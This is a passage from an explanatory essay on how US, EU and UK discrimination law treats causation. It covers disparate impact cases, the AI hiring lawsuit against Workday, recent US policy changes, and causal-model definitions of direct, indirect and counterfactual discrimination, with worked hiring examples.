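It also objected to comparing the two workforces, because production-line workers were not the pool from which the company could hire accountants or boat captains. The racial gap between the workforces might therefore have existed under any hiring rule. In causal terms, the workers had measured a gap without estimating what it would have been if the company had behaved differently.

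*Wards Cove* also left claimants with the burden of persuasion on business justification. In 1991, Congress shifted that burden to the employer but kept the requirement of a specific cause.

The phrase "robust causality" comes from a housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit accused the state of awarding too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. It added that a "robust causality requirement" must protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". For example, if federal law left the state little discretion over where the credits went, the state's policy might not be the cause. The trial judge later ruled against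 the non-profit because it had not identified a specific policy or proved that one had caused the pattern.

The Court did not explain how a robust cause differs from an ordinary one. Nearly every disparity has a history that predates the defendant's policy, so liability depends heavily on what it means to "create" a disparity.

### Does the claimant have to explain the group's starting point?

The Fourth Circuit faced that problem in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018). A mobile home park in Virginia required every adult resident to prove legal status in the United States. Four Latino families faced eviction because the mothers could not. The families' expert estimated that 36.4% of Latino residents of Virginia were undocumented, compared with 3.6% of everyone else, so the policy was ten times as likely to exclude a Latino person.

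The trial judge thought this was not enough because the park had not caused Latinos to make up so much of the undocumented population. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, two to one, holding that it was enough that the policy itself exposed Latino tenants to eviction at a higher rate. The dissenting judge would have treated the make-up of the undocumented population as a disparity that the park did not create.

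The majority's answer is better because the dissent's approach would have defeated the claim in *Griggs*, where Duke Power did not cause Black North Carolinians to leave school earlier than white ones. In a causal graph, one arrow runs from ethnicity to immigration status and another from status to eviction. The gap in evictions depends on both, and as in *Bostock*, an outcome can have more than one but-for cause. The park controlled the second arrow. Without its policy, nobody would face eviction over status, and this gap would disappear whatever the reason for the first arrow.

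On this reading, robust causality still has work to do. It excludes a gap that would have been there without the policy, or one that a different rule produced. It does not require the claimant to explain why the group started out behind. (The UK Supreme Court took the same view of British law in *Essop v. Home Office* in 2017.)

However, US courts have not settled on it. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Dallas landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers, most of whom were Black, partly because the claimant had not alleged that the landlords' policy caused Black people to be the dominant group among voucher holders. This reasoning is very close to the argument that failed in Virginia.

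Proving causation was not enough for the Virginia families to win their case. The park said it feared prosecution for harbouring people who were in the country illegally, and the Fourth Circuit did not reject that justification until 2024, six years after its ruling on causation.

### An algorithm as the practice

*Mobley v. Workday* applies the test to software. Workday sells a recruitment platform that many employers use to screen applicants. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer could consider him.

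The particular practice challenged in the complaint is the screening tool. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue, partly on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had no hiring rates for different groups. He relied on the number of rejections, the platform shared by all the applications, and timing. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

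Those facts support an inference that software made the decision, but they are much weaker evidence of a gap between older and younger applicants, because one man's rejections can't show how the tool treats the two groups. A claimant may not need that comparison to get past a motion to dismiss, when the judge takes the alleged facts as true, but will need it to win. In 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim, despite Workday's argument that its customers use the tools in different ways. Workday may raise that argument again to dispute causation, since an employer's own settings and choices could account for part of any gap.

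The lawsuit was still at the pleading stage in June 2026, when the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) calls the decision a warning to employers. The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" and suggested that it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states, as reported in Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings did not decide whether the software disadvantages anyone.

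A scoring model may combine hundreds of features, and a claimant who had to isolate the effect of each would rarely succeed. Treating the model as one practice removes that requirement. If the model produces a single score, there is a good case for treating it as one practice even without the exception for inseparable elements, much as the examination in *Teal* was one practice although it had many questions.

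### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The federal government now reads the statute much more narrowly. The chair of the EEOC asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether disparate impact law was constitutional as the agency applied it. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that it was not. To save the statute, the office proposed three limits and described each as essential.

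The first concerns business necessity. An employer would have to show only that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements would be presumed to be job related, and an employer could be liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job.

Under the second limit, robust causality, the claimant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, "not external factors or other employer practices". The claimant must also allege facts at the start of the lawsuit that make this plausible. The third limit requires the claimant to prove that an available alternative would cause less disparity and work equally well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

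Together, these limits would shift a claimant's main task from showing that the practice caused the disparity to showing that a discriminatory motive caused the practice. The Office of Legal Counsel regards disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase it takes from Justice Antonin Scalia. On this view, a practice that widens a gap matters only if the circumstances suggest that the employer wanted the gap.

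The office relies heavily for this on *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court had decided six weeks earlier. The Court struck down a second majority-Black congressional district that Louisiana had drawn to comply with Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids voting practices that result in racial discrimination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the Court held that a state violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must now produce an alternative map that meets all the state's legitimate aims, including partisan ones, and must separate the influence of race from that of party. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the required proof of motive "nearly impossible" to obtain.

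The opinion's constitutional argument is serious because the government may not push private employers into racial discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city threw out a promotion test because it feared a lawsuit over the results. But an employer that fears a lawsuit can also check whether its test predicts good work, or drop a pointless requirement, as Duke Power could have done. The opinion supports its prediction about employers mainly with judicial opinions and legal scholarship, which can't show how often employers choose quotas instead.

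The proposed limits are also hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress stated in the 1991 Act that it was codifying "business necessity" and "job related" as the Supreme Court had used them in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. The list of presumptively lawful requirements includes high school diplomas and aptitude tests, the same requirements the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office replies that Duke Power's history suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court reasoned that good intent did not save the requirements.

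The third limit has a similar problem, because the statute lets claimants win either if the employer fails to justify the practice or if it refuses a suitable alternative. The opinion describes the alternative as a final step that arises once the employer has justified the practice, yet it concludes that all three limits are "essential prerequisites to any imposition of liability".

*Callais* may not apply to private employers either. The Court tied its reading of Section 2 to the limits on Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional discrimination by governments. Congress regulates private employers mainly through its power over interstate commerce, which has no such limit. Without *Callais*, the office would be left with its separate argument about pressure on employers.

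The second limit has the most support in earlier cases, but its reference to "external factors" is ambiguous. It may mean only that a claimant can't sue over a gap that the practice did not widen, which would restate *Wards Cove*. If it also covers the reasons fewer members of one group meet a requirement, it revives the argument that the Fourth Circuit rejected in *Reyes*.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach on policy grounds. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that existing civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable. This is a strong argument against a test based on motive, because an employer may not know that its software disadvantages a group, and the software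 itself has no motive.

The Justice Department announced that businesses could use tests related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII simply because groups get different results. Executive agencies treat the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions as binding, but courts, states and private claimants do not have to, so a judge may disagree with the department.

### What the government has withdrawn, and which claims remain

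The opinion is part of a wider withdrawal that began with Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and will now treat a school policy that harms one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management has removed the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring, citing the June opinion. On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately.

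The EEOC is also moving to rescind the Uniform Guidelines for private employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and cautions that such dates often slip. By October the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even on the agency's timetable, the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, would still be in effect in December 2026.

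Repealing the guidelines would not change Title VII. Under that statute, the EEOC can issue binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the guidelines never had the force of law on what counts as discrimination. Employers would lose an officially approved method of proving that a test is job related, but they would still have to prove it. Courts may keep using the guidelines' principles, according to National Law Review.

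Private claimants and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate impact provision, and tenants can still rely on *Inclusive Communities*. Older workers have a similar claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, although an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The June opinion expressly does not cover age claims, so it does not affect the part of *Mobley* that other applicants have been able to join. Many states also have their own disparate impact laws, and some jurisdictions require audits of automated hiring tools.

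Students are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate impact rules under Title VI. That left enforcement to the agencies, and it ends when an agency repeals its rules.

Workers who can still sue may find it harder to prove the gap. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted two to one in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. The agency argues that the reports are burdensome and unnecessary for enforcement. The reports would not prove causation under *Wards Cove* anyway, because they cover a company's workforce and not its applicants. A second proposal on the agency's agenda matters more for proving causation, because it would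 end the duty to keep records that allow an analysis of each selection procedure by race, sex and ethnicity. Claimants need that data to connect a particular practice to a gap.

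## What proof of causation do courts in the European Union and Britain require?

European claimants also struggle to find out how an employer chose between people. EU and British law deal with this mainly by shifting the burden of proof. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none, so the claimant may never have to explain exactly how the disadvantage came about.

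### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU's rules are in several directives, which member states must turn into national law. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". Section 13 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers less favourable treatment "because of" any protected characteristic.

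The words "would be" allow a hypothetical comparator. If no suitable real person can be compared with the claimant, a court can ask how the employer would have treated such a person. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre turned down a pregnant applicant. Although all the other candidates were women, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, found direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy.

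A hypothetical comparator is a counterfactual, so, as in *Bostock*, someone has to decide what stays the same when the characteristic changes. The Equality Act requires "no material difference" between the two cases, which leaves courts to decide which differences are material. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65, so only he had to pay. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that Mr James would have swum free but for his sex. The council's aim of helping people on low incomes was irrelevant.

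But-for cause is not always necessary. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that race need only have had a significant influence, even a subconscious one, on a decision. Bavli's racist employer, who also had a stronger candidate, would therefore be liable in Britain. The tribunal would consider the stronger candidate when calculating lost earnings, which British tribunals reduce according to the chance that the claimant would have lost the job anyway. An applicant who had a 30% chance of getting the job can recover about 30% of the lost earnings. Uncertainty about the probability of necessity, which could defeat a but-for claim in the United States, would affect the size of the award in Britain.

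A good reason is generally no defence to direct discrimination. The Race Equality Directive has exceptions for genuine occupational requirements and for positive action to make up for disadvantages linked to race. The Equality Act has its own exceptions, including one that lets lenders use age when pricing risk. Unusually, age also has a general defence of justification, as Beale notes in a paper on the burden of proof. Otherwise, even an accurate prediction does not excuse the treatment. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) gives the example of insurers, which had statistics to support setting prices by sex but had to stop doing so in 2012 because of a 2011 Court of Justice ruling.

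Indirect discrimination concerns an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. Under the Equality Act, it must also put the claimant at that disadvantage. The respondent, the party defending the claim, can justify the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This justification is the counterpart of business necessity, but a respondent may also have to show that no less harmful practice would have achieved the aim. In the United States, the claimant has to prove that such an alternative exists.

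### The shift in the burden of proof

The Race Equality Directive requires a claimant to establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The respondent must then prove that it did not. Section 136 of the Equality Act has much the same effect. If a tribunal could find discrimination "in the absence of any other explanation", it must do so unless the respondent shows otherwise.

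This goes further than the *McDonnell Douglas* framework, under which a US employer only has to produce evidence of another reason. A European claimant who has raised the presumption wins even if the evidence about the real reason is evenly split.

Raising a presumption of discrimination can be hard. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that a difference in characteristic and a difference in treatment are not enough by themselves. *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) concerned a postman from Nigeria who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company. Royal Mail did not call as witnesses the managers who had rejected him. The UK Supreme Court held that he still had to prove facts pointing to discrimination, and that the tribunal was free to infer nothing from the managers' absence.

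### Hidden pay criteria, refused disclosure and electricity meters

The Court of Justice has nevertheless let claimants raise the presumption with very little detail about causes. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid the same basic wage to everyone in a pay grade and then added individual supplements. According to ICLR's *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), the supplements depended on "criteria known only to employer". A union had figures for 157 workers showing that men earned 6.85% more than women on average, but it could not identify the criterion responsible because employees saw only their total pay.

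In *Danfoss* (1989), the European Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women in a fairly large group earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. A few months earlier, in *Wards Cove*, the US Supreme Court had required claimants to identify the practice that caused the gap. Under *Danfoss*, the employer can't benefit from having hidden that practice. A 2023 directive on pay transparency, with a June 2026 deadline for member states, goes further. An employer that has not met its duties to disclose pay information generally has to disprove pay discrimination, even if the worker has no figures showing that women earn less on average.

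Job applicants usually have even less information. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer living in Germany, applied twice for a job as a software developer at Speech Design. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person hired. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to see it. But the court also held that the company's refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination, as could its failure to interview her although it did not dispute her qualifications. This was not enough, and Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013.

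The fullest guidance on what can raise a presumption of discrimination comes from *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Anelia Nikolova ran a shop in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company had put the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres up, where customers could hardly read them. In other districts, the meters were less than two metres from the ground. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

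Nikolova was not Roma. The Court held that she could still bring a claim, because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours and their ethnicity was the alleged reason for it. (Britain added a similar rule for indirect discrimination to the Equality Act in 2024.) It then listed facts that the Bulgarian court could consider:

- The company used the high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
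- In other cases it had blamed Roma for most of the tampering.
- It produced no evidence of tampering, which it described as common knowledge.
- It had applied the practice to every household for nearly 25 years, whether or not anyone there had interfered with a meter.

An analyst would want to know how much tampering occurred in each district, and whether the company also raised the meters in non-Roma districts with as much tampering. Nikolova did not have to supply that comparison. If the Bulgarian court found a presumption of discrimination, the company would have to prove that ethnicity had not "in any way" influenced the practice. Missing data on tampering, the rival explanation, would then count against the company.

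Even if it succeeded, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. Bulgarian law also required claimants in indirect discrimination cases to show that ethnicity was the reason for the disadvantage, but the Court held that EU law did not allow this requirement. The disadvantage also did not have to be especially serious. The Bulgarian court never had to apply the ruling to Nikolova's meter because the company agreed to lower the meters before judgment, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

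### *Essop v Home Office*

In *Essop and others v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided how much a claimant must explain in an indirect discrimination case. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff who wanted promotion to certain grades to pass a Core Skills Assessment, a general test that was the same for every role. Those who passed then took a second test for the particular job. Mr Essop, an immigration officer since 1995, was the lead claimant among 49 people who had failed the first test.

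In 2010, occupational psychologists working for the Home Office found large gaps in pass rates. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The likelihood of each gap arising by chance was 0.1%, but nobody knew the reason for either.

The Home Office argued that the claimants had to show why the practice disadvantaged their group. The employment tribunal agreed, the appeal tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the claimants. Lady Hale pointed out in *Essop* that no British or EU definition of indirect discrimination had ever required an explanation of why a practice disadvantages a group. For example, women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, and there is no generally accepted explanation.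 Requiring a high chess grade for a job would still put women at a disadvantage.

According to Lady Hale, direct discrimination requires a causal link between the protected characteristic and the less favourable treatment, while indirect discrimination requires one between the practice and the disadvantage that both the group and the individual suffer. In a causal graph of the Home Office's test, unknown factors connect race to the score, and the score determines eligibility for promotion. The claimants had to prove only that the score determined eligibility, which was obvious because the Home Office had made that rule.

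Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Essop v Home Office* takes the decision to mean that claimants can prove the causal link from "mere correlation". That reading is fair for a test that people must pass to be promoted, since anyone who fails is denied promotion whatever the reason for the low score. It is less safe when an employer merely prefers applicants with a certificate, because the overall hiring gap would not show how much of the disadvantage came from that preference. Lady Hale also warned that "a correlation is not the same as a causal link".

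The Home Office also argued that people who had failed for reasons unrelated to the gap in pass rates might "coat tail" on the other claims. How many there could be depends on how hard the test was. If 80% of white candidates passed, about 32% of minority ethnic candidates did. Of every 100 minority ethnic candidates, 68 would then have failed, compared with 20 at the white pass rate, so the gap would account for 48 of the 68 failures. If only 20% of white candidates passed, the gap would account for 12 of 92 failures.

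Lady Hale replied that an employer can defeat an individual claim by showing that the person failed because they did not prepare, went to the wrong place or did not finish the test. This is not a pure but-for standard, because without the requirement such a person would also have been eligible for promotion, which makes the requirement a but-for cause of their exclusion too. The Court in effect chose between two but-for causes, the requirement and the candidate's conduct, and held the candidate responsible.

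In the same judgment, the Court also decided the appeal of Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain who challenged a pay scale that rose with length of service. The Prison Service began putting Muslim chaplains on salaries only in 2002, and in 2011 their average basic pay was £31,847, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The Court of Appeal thought the only material cause was that Muslims had started later, which had nothing to do with being Muslim. Lady Hale replied that one could say the same of almost any reason for a group's disadvantage. The pay scale and the late start were both but-for causes, because removing either would have closed the gap.

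She also rejected a comparison limited to chaplains who had started since 2002. It would have left out many of the longer-serving Christians and so hidden the disadvantage that the pay scale produced. Mr Naeem still lost, because the employment tribunal had accepted that the scale was proportionate during the transition to a shorter one. As in *Reyes*, proving causation did not settle whether the practice was justified.

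### Do courts need a causal graph?

Sargeant and Magnusson argue that legal causation differs from the causal structure that much fairness research assumes. They divide an automated decision into two parts. In lending, for example, a model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, and the bank then chooses the best action for itself given that probability. A protected characteristic can affect the choice by changing either the bank's estimate of the risk or how much the bank values lending to that person.

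The legal question is whether a protected characteristic, or a practice that disadvantages people who share it, affected the bank's decision. Sargeant and Magnusson object that researchers often model the causes of the outcome instead. Even a perfect model of why people default would not show why a bank refused someone a loan. Sargeant and Magnusson also object that researchers often assume they know the true causal structure.

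In a Finnish case about credit for online purchases, a bank scored applicants using their sex, age, first language and place of residence, but not their income. It refused a man who would have got the credit if he had been a woman. Changing the applicant's sex in the bank's formula was enough to show this, so nobody needed a graph of the causes of default. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice.

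For less obvious cases, Sargeant and Magnusson propose a measure called conditional estimation parity. It requires a model's average error, meaning its estimated probability minus the true one, to be the same for different groups with the same legitimate characteristics. Suppose that women and men with similar finances all have a true default risk of 10%, but a model estimates 15% for the women and 10% for the men. The average error is five percentage points for the women and zero for the men, so the model fails. In practice, nobody observes the true risk. In the Finnish case, Sargeant and Magnusson infer the error from the tribunal's conclusion that there should be no difference between Finnish and Swedish speakers, so the measure depended on a judgment the tribunal had already made.

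Binkyte and colleagues are more hopeful about causal graphs. They argue that courts faced with opaque software rely on general expert opinion about whether it works well, because examining it in detail is impractical. One of their examples is *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey criminal case about DNA-matching software, where experts estimated that a full examination would take eight and a half years. The example is weaker than they suggest, since the appeal court ordered the company to let the defence examine the source code. But that was a murder case, and someone refused a loan is unlikely to have the money for such an examination.

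They propose analysing the software's decisions instead. An algorithm first proposes a causal graph by testing which variables remain associated when others stay fixed. Experts in hiring or lending then correct the graph and sort the mediators into those that justify a difference, such as relevant experience, and those that only stand in for the protected characteristic, such as an address. Finally, the analyst estimates the effect along each path. If changing the characteristic would change the decision through an unjustified path, the claimant has evidence for the but-for test.

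Sargeant and Magnusson's objection does not defeat this proposal, because the outcome in these graphs is the decision itself. A more serious problem is that experts would settle a legal issue when they sort the mediators. In Mr Naeem's case, for example, the employer had to justify linking pay to length of service, even though longer service may look like a good reason for higher pay. Binkyte and colleagues also acknowledge that small changes to a graph can produce very different estimates and that discovery algorithms often give conflicting results.

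European claimants also need causal evidence less than the proposal implies. *Danfoss* and *Essop* show that a claimant can sometimes succeed by showing a gap between groups, without explaining the reason for it. A causal graph may be more useful to a respondent who has to disprove discrimination, or to a claimant challenging one of several factors in a decision. Either would need data on how the system treated many people, which is often the hardest thing for a claimant to get.

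### Access to evidence about AI systems

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. The customer does not see the reason and cannot tell whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women, and the bank may not know either. *Danfoss* suggests that a court could require the bank to prove that its opaque system does not discriminate, but that case was about equal pay, and the union already had figures showing a pay gap.

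The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have let courts order companies to give claimants evidence about high-risk AI systems. Binkyte and colleagues built much of their legal argument on the proposal, although they criticised its scope. They expected the evidence to show whether a company had followed the rules on matters such as human oversight, but not to include what claimants would need for a causal analysis.

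The AI Act treats many systems for hiring, admissions and credit scoring as high-risk. Their developers will have to check training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logs. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date is now December 2, 2027. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). As of December 2026, a rejected applicant therefore can't assume that the documentation exists. Where it does, the Act will require companies to show it to regulators but not to claimants.

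The Act also contains a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The right is in a later chapter, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in section 1, so a claimant who relied on the right before December 2027 could expect a dispute about whether it applied.

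Data protection law is more useful for now. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data. One way to provide it might be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This counterfactual could be strong evidence of direct discrimination if the data included her sex or age. It would not show how the system treated other people, which she would need to know for an indirect discrimination claim.

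Companies may find it easier to produce those figures. The July amendments give them a wider legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick. A bank could then compare refusal rates by ethnicity, but a rejected customer would have no automatic right to the results. If the bank refused to disclose them, the customer could ask a court to take that into account, as Meister did.

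## How do causal models define and measure discrimination?

With data on how an employer treated many people, a claimant or regulator can use a causal model to divide the gap between two groups into parts. A regression has already split the hypothetical employer's 19-point gap into parts of 10 and 9 points. A causal model also defines each part exactly and shows what an analyst must assume to interpret the parts causally.

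### The equations behind the hiring table

In symbols, a structural causal model is ⟨V, U, F, P(u)⟩: the explained variables, the outside factors, the equations and the distribution of the outside factors. For the invented employer, V contains group, certificate (C) and hiring (H). Let *a* be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. If there is no confounding, these equations reproduce the hiring table:

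- *a* = 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the other half
- C = 1 if *u* < 0.3 + 0.3*a*
- H = 1 if *v* < 0.1 + 0.1*a* + 0.3C

Here *u* and *v* are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The number *u* stands for everything else that affects whether someone gets a certificate, such as money or interest, and *v* for everything else that affects the employer's decision. For A applicants with a certificate, the last line gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the employer hires half of them.

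The analyst intervenes on group by replacing the first line with a fixed value and leaving the other two unchanged. Each applicant keeps the same *u* and *v*, so the analyst compares the same people under two conditions. H(A) is the hiring result an applicant would get with group set to A, and C(A) is the certificate status the applicant would then have.

The total gap needs none of this:

P(H = 1 | A) − P(H = 1 | B) = 0.38 − 0.19 = 0.19

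The total gap is the hiring rate among A applicants minus the rate among B applicants. It doesn't show why the rates differ. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) compares two imaginary universities that both admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. At the first, science departments admit 80% of applicants and arts departments admit 10%, regardless of gender, but 70% of men apply to science and only 50% of women do. At the second, every department admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Only the second university takes gender into account when admitting applicants.

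### Direct and indirect effects

The total effect of group is P(H(A)) − P(H(B)), the probability of being hired if everyone were a member of A minus the probability if everyone were a member of B. Without confounding, it equals the total gap.

To split it, the analyst has to imagine an applicant who belongs to one group in the employer's eyes and to the other as far as certificates are concerned. H(A, C(B)) is the result for someone whom the employer treats as a member of A, but who has the certificate status they would have as a member of B. The natural direct effect is then:

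P(H(A, C(B))) − P(H(B))

The direct effect is how much the hiring rate of B applicants would change if the employer treated them as members of A but their certificates stayed the same. The 30% of B applicants with a certificate would be hired at A's rate of 50%, and the other 70% at A's rate of 20%. Their overall hiring rate would be 15% + 14% = 29%, which is 10 percentage points above the actual 19%.

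The natural indirect effect changes the certificates and leaves the treatment alone:

P(H(B, C(A))) − P(H(B))

If 60% of B applicants had certificates, as in group A, and the employer still treated them as members of B, it would hire 24% + 4% = 28% of them. The indirect effect is therefore 9 points. (Both effects are "natural" because each person has the certificate status that would arise in one group or the other. The analyst doesn't assign everyone the same one.)

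| | With B's certificates | With A's certificates |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated as B** | 19% | 28% |
| **Treated as A** | 29% | 38% |

The two effects add up to 19 because group membership and the certificate don't interact. A certificate adds 30 points in either group, and belonging to B subtracts 10 points with or without a certificate.

Now suppose the employer gives B applicants no credit for a certificate and hires 20% of them regardless, while treating A applicants as before.

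| | With B's certificates | With A's certificates |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated as B** | 20% | 20% |
| **Treated as A** | 29% | 38% |

The gap is now 18 points. The direct effect is 9 points, and the indirect effect is zero because extra certificates would not raise B applicants' hiring rate. The other 9 points appear only if both group and certificates change. Plečko and Bareinboim get an exact split by measuring the indirect effect in reverse, giving A applicants B's certificates. The A applicants' hiring rate would fall from 38% to 29%, and this 9-point drop plus the 9-point direct effect equals the 18-point gap.

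An analyst could also start with the certificates. The indirect effect would then be zero and the direct effect 18 points, so the employer would prefer the first order and a claimant the second. To avoid choosing, Plečko and Bareinboim average the two, which here gives a direct effect of 13.5 points and an indirect effect of 4.5. But the average is a convention and doesn't correspond to any change the employer could make. If the aim is to find how many actual B applicants lost a job through unequal treatment, the relevant figure is 9 points, because those applicants have B's certificates.

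Averaging over people can also hide discrimination. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a start-up hires young men at a rate 20 percentage points higher than young women, and older women at a rate 20 points higher than older men. Half of the applicants are young, so the two gaps cancel out and the natural direct effect of gender is zero. Averaging only over the women, who tend to be younger, gives a direct effect of less than 4 points, and averaging only over young applicants gives 20. A direct effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that an employer ignores gender, though a nonzero effect is evidence that it reacts to gender, provided the model is right.

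### Effects along particular paths

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which mediators the model includes. Suppose the invented employer's software has no information about group, but takes 20 percentage points off the hiring chances of anyone from a certain district, where 60% of B applicants and 10% of A applicants live. Because the share living there is 50 percentage points higher for B, the penalty lowers B's hiring rate by 10 points relative to A's. If home district and certificate are unrelated within each group, and hiring chances start from 22% instead of 10%, this software produces exactly the same hiring table. An analyst without the addresses would report a direct effect of 10 points, while an analyst with them would report a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 10 points through the district.

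A path-specific effect measures what passes along a chosen route. Binkyte and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to:

P(H(A along the chosen path, B along all others)) − P(H(B))

A path-specific effect is the change in B's hiring rate if group A's influence reached the decision only by one route. For the software, the effect is 9 points through the certificate and 10 through the district. An employer might defend one but not the other, so combining them into a single indirect effect of 19 points would be of little use to either side.

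The separate effects may be impossible to calculate if one mediator influences another. If the district has no training college, living there also makes people less likely to get a certificate, so part of the effect runs from group to district to certificate to hiring. Binkyte and colleagues expect such links to be common, for example between social status and education. An analyst can then measure the mediators' combined effect, but this doesn't separate the effects of each mediator, a distinction that a court may care about.

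### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition for individuals in 2017, which they called counterfactual fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same for a person who had belonged to another group. Plečko and Bareinboim think the original wording leaves room for two readings. Either every individual's result must stay the same, or the probability of each result must stay the same among people with the same group and recorded characteristics. For a B applicant with certificate status *c*, the second reading requires:

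P(H(A) | B, C = *c*) = P(H(B) | B, C = *c*)

In words, B applicants with a given certificate status would have had the same chance of a job if they had belonged to A. Certificate status identifies the applicants but does not stay fixed when their group changes, so some of those without a certificate would have had one if they had belonged to A. The corresponding equation must also hold for A applicants.

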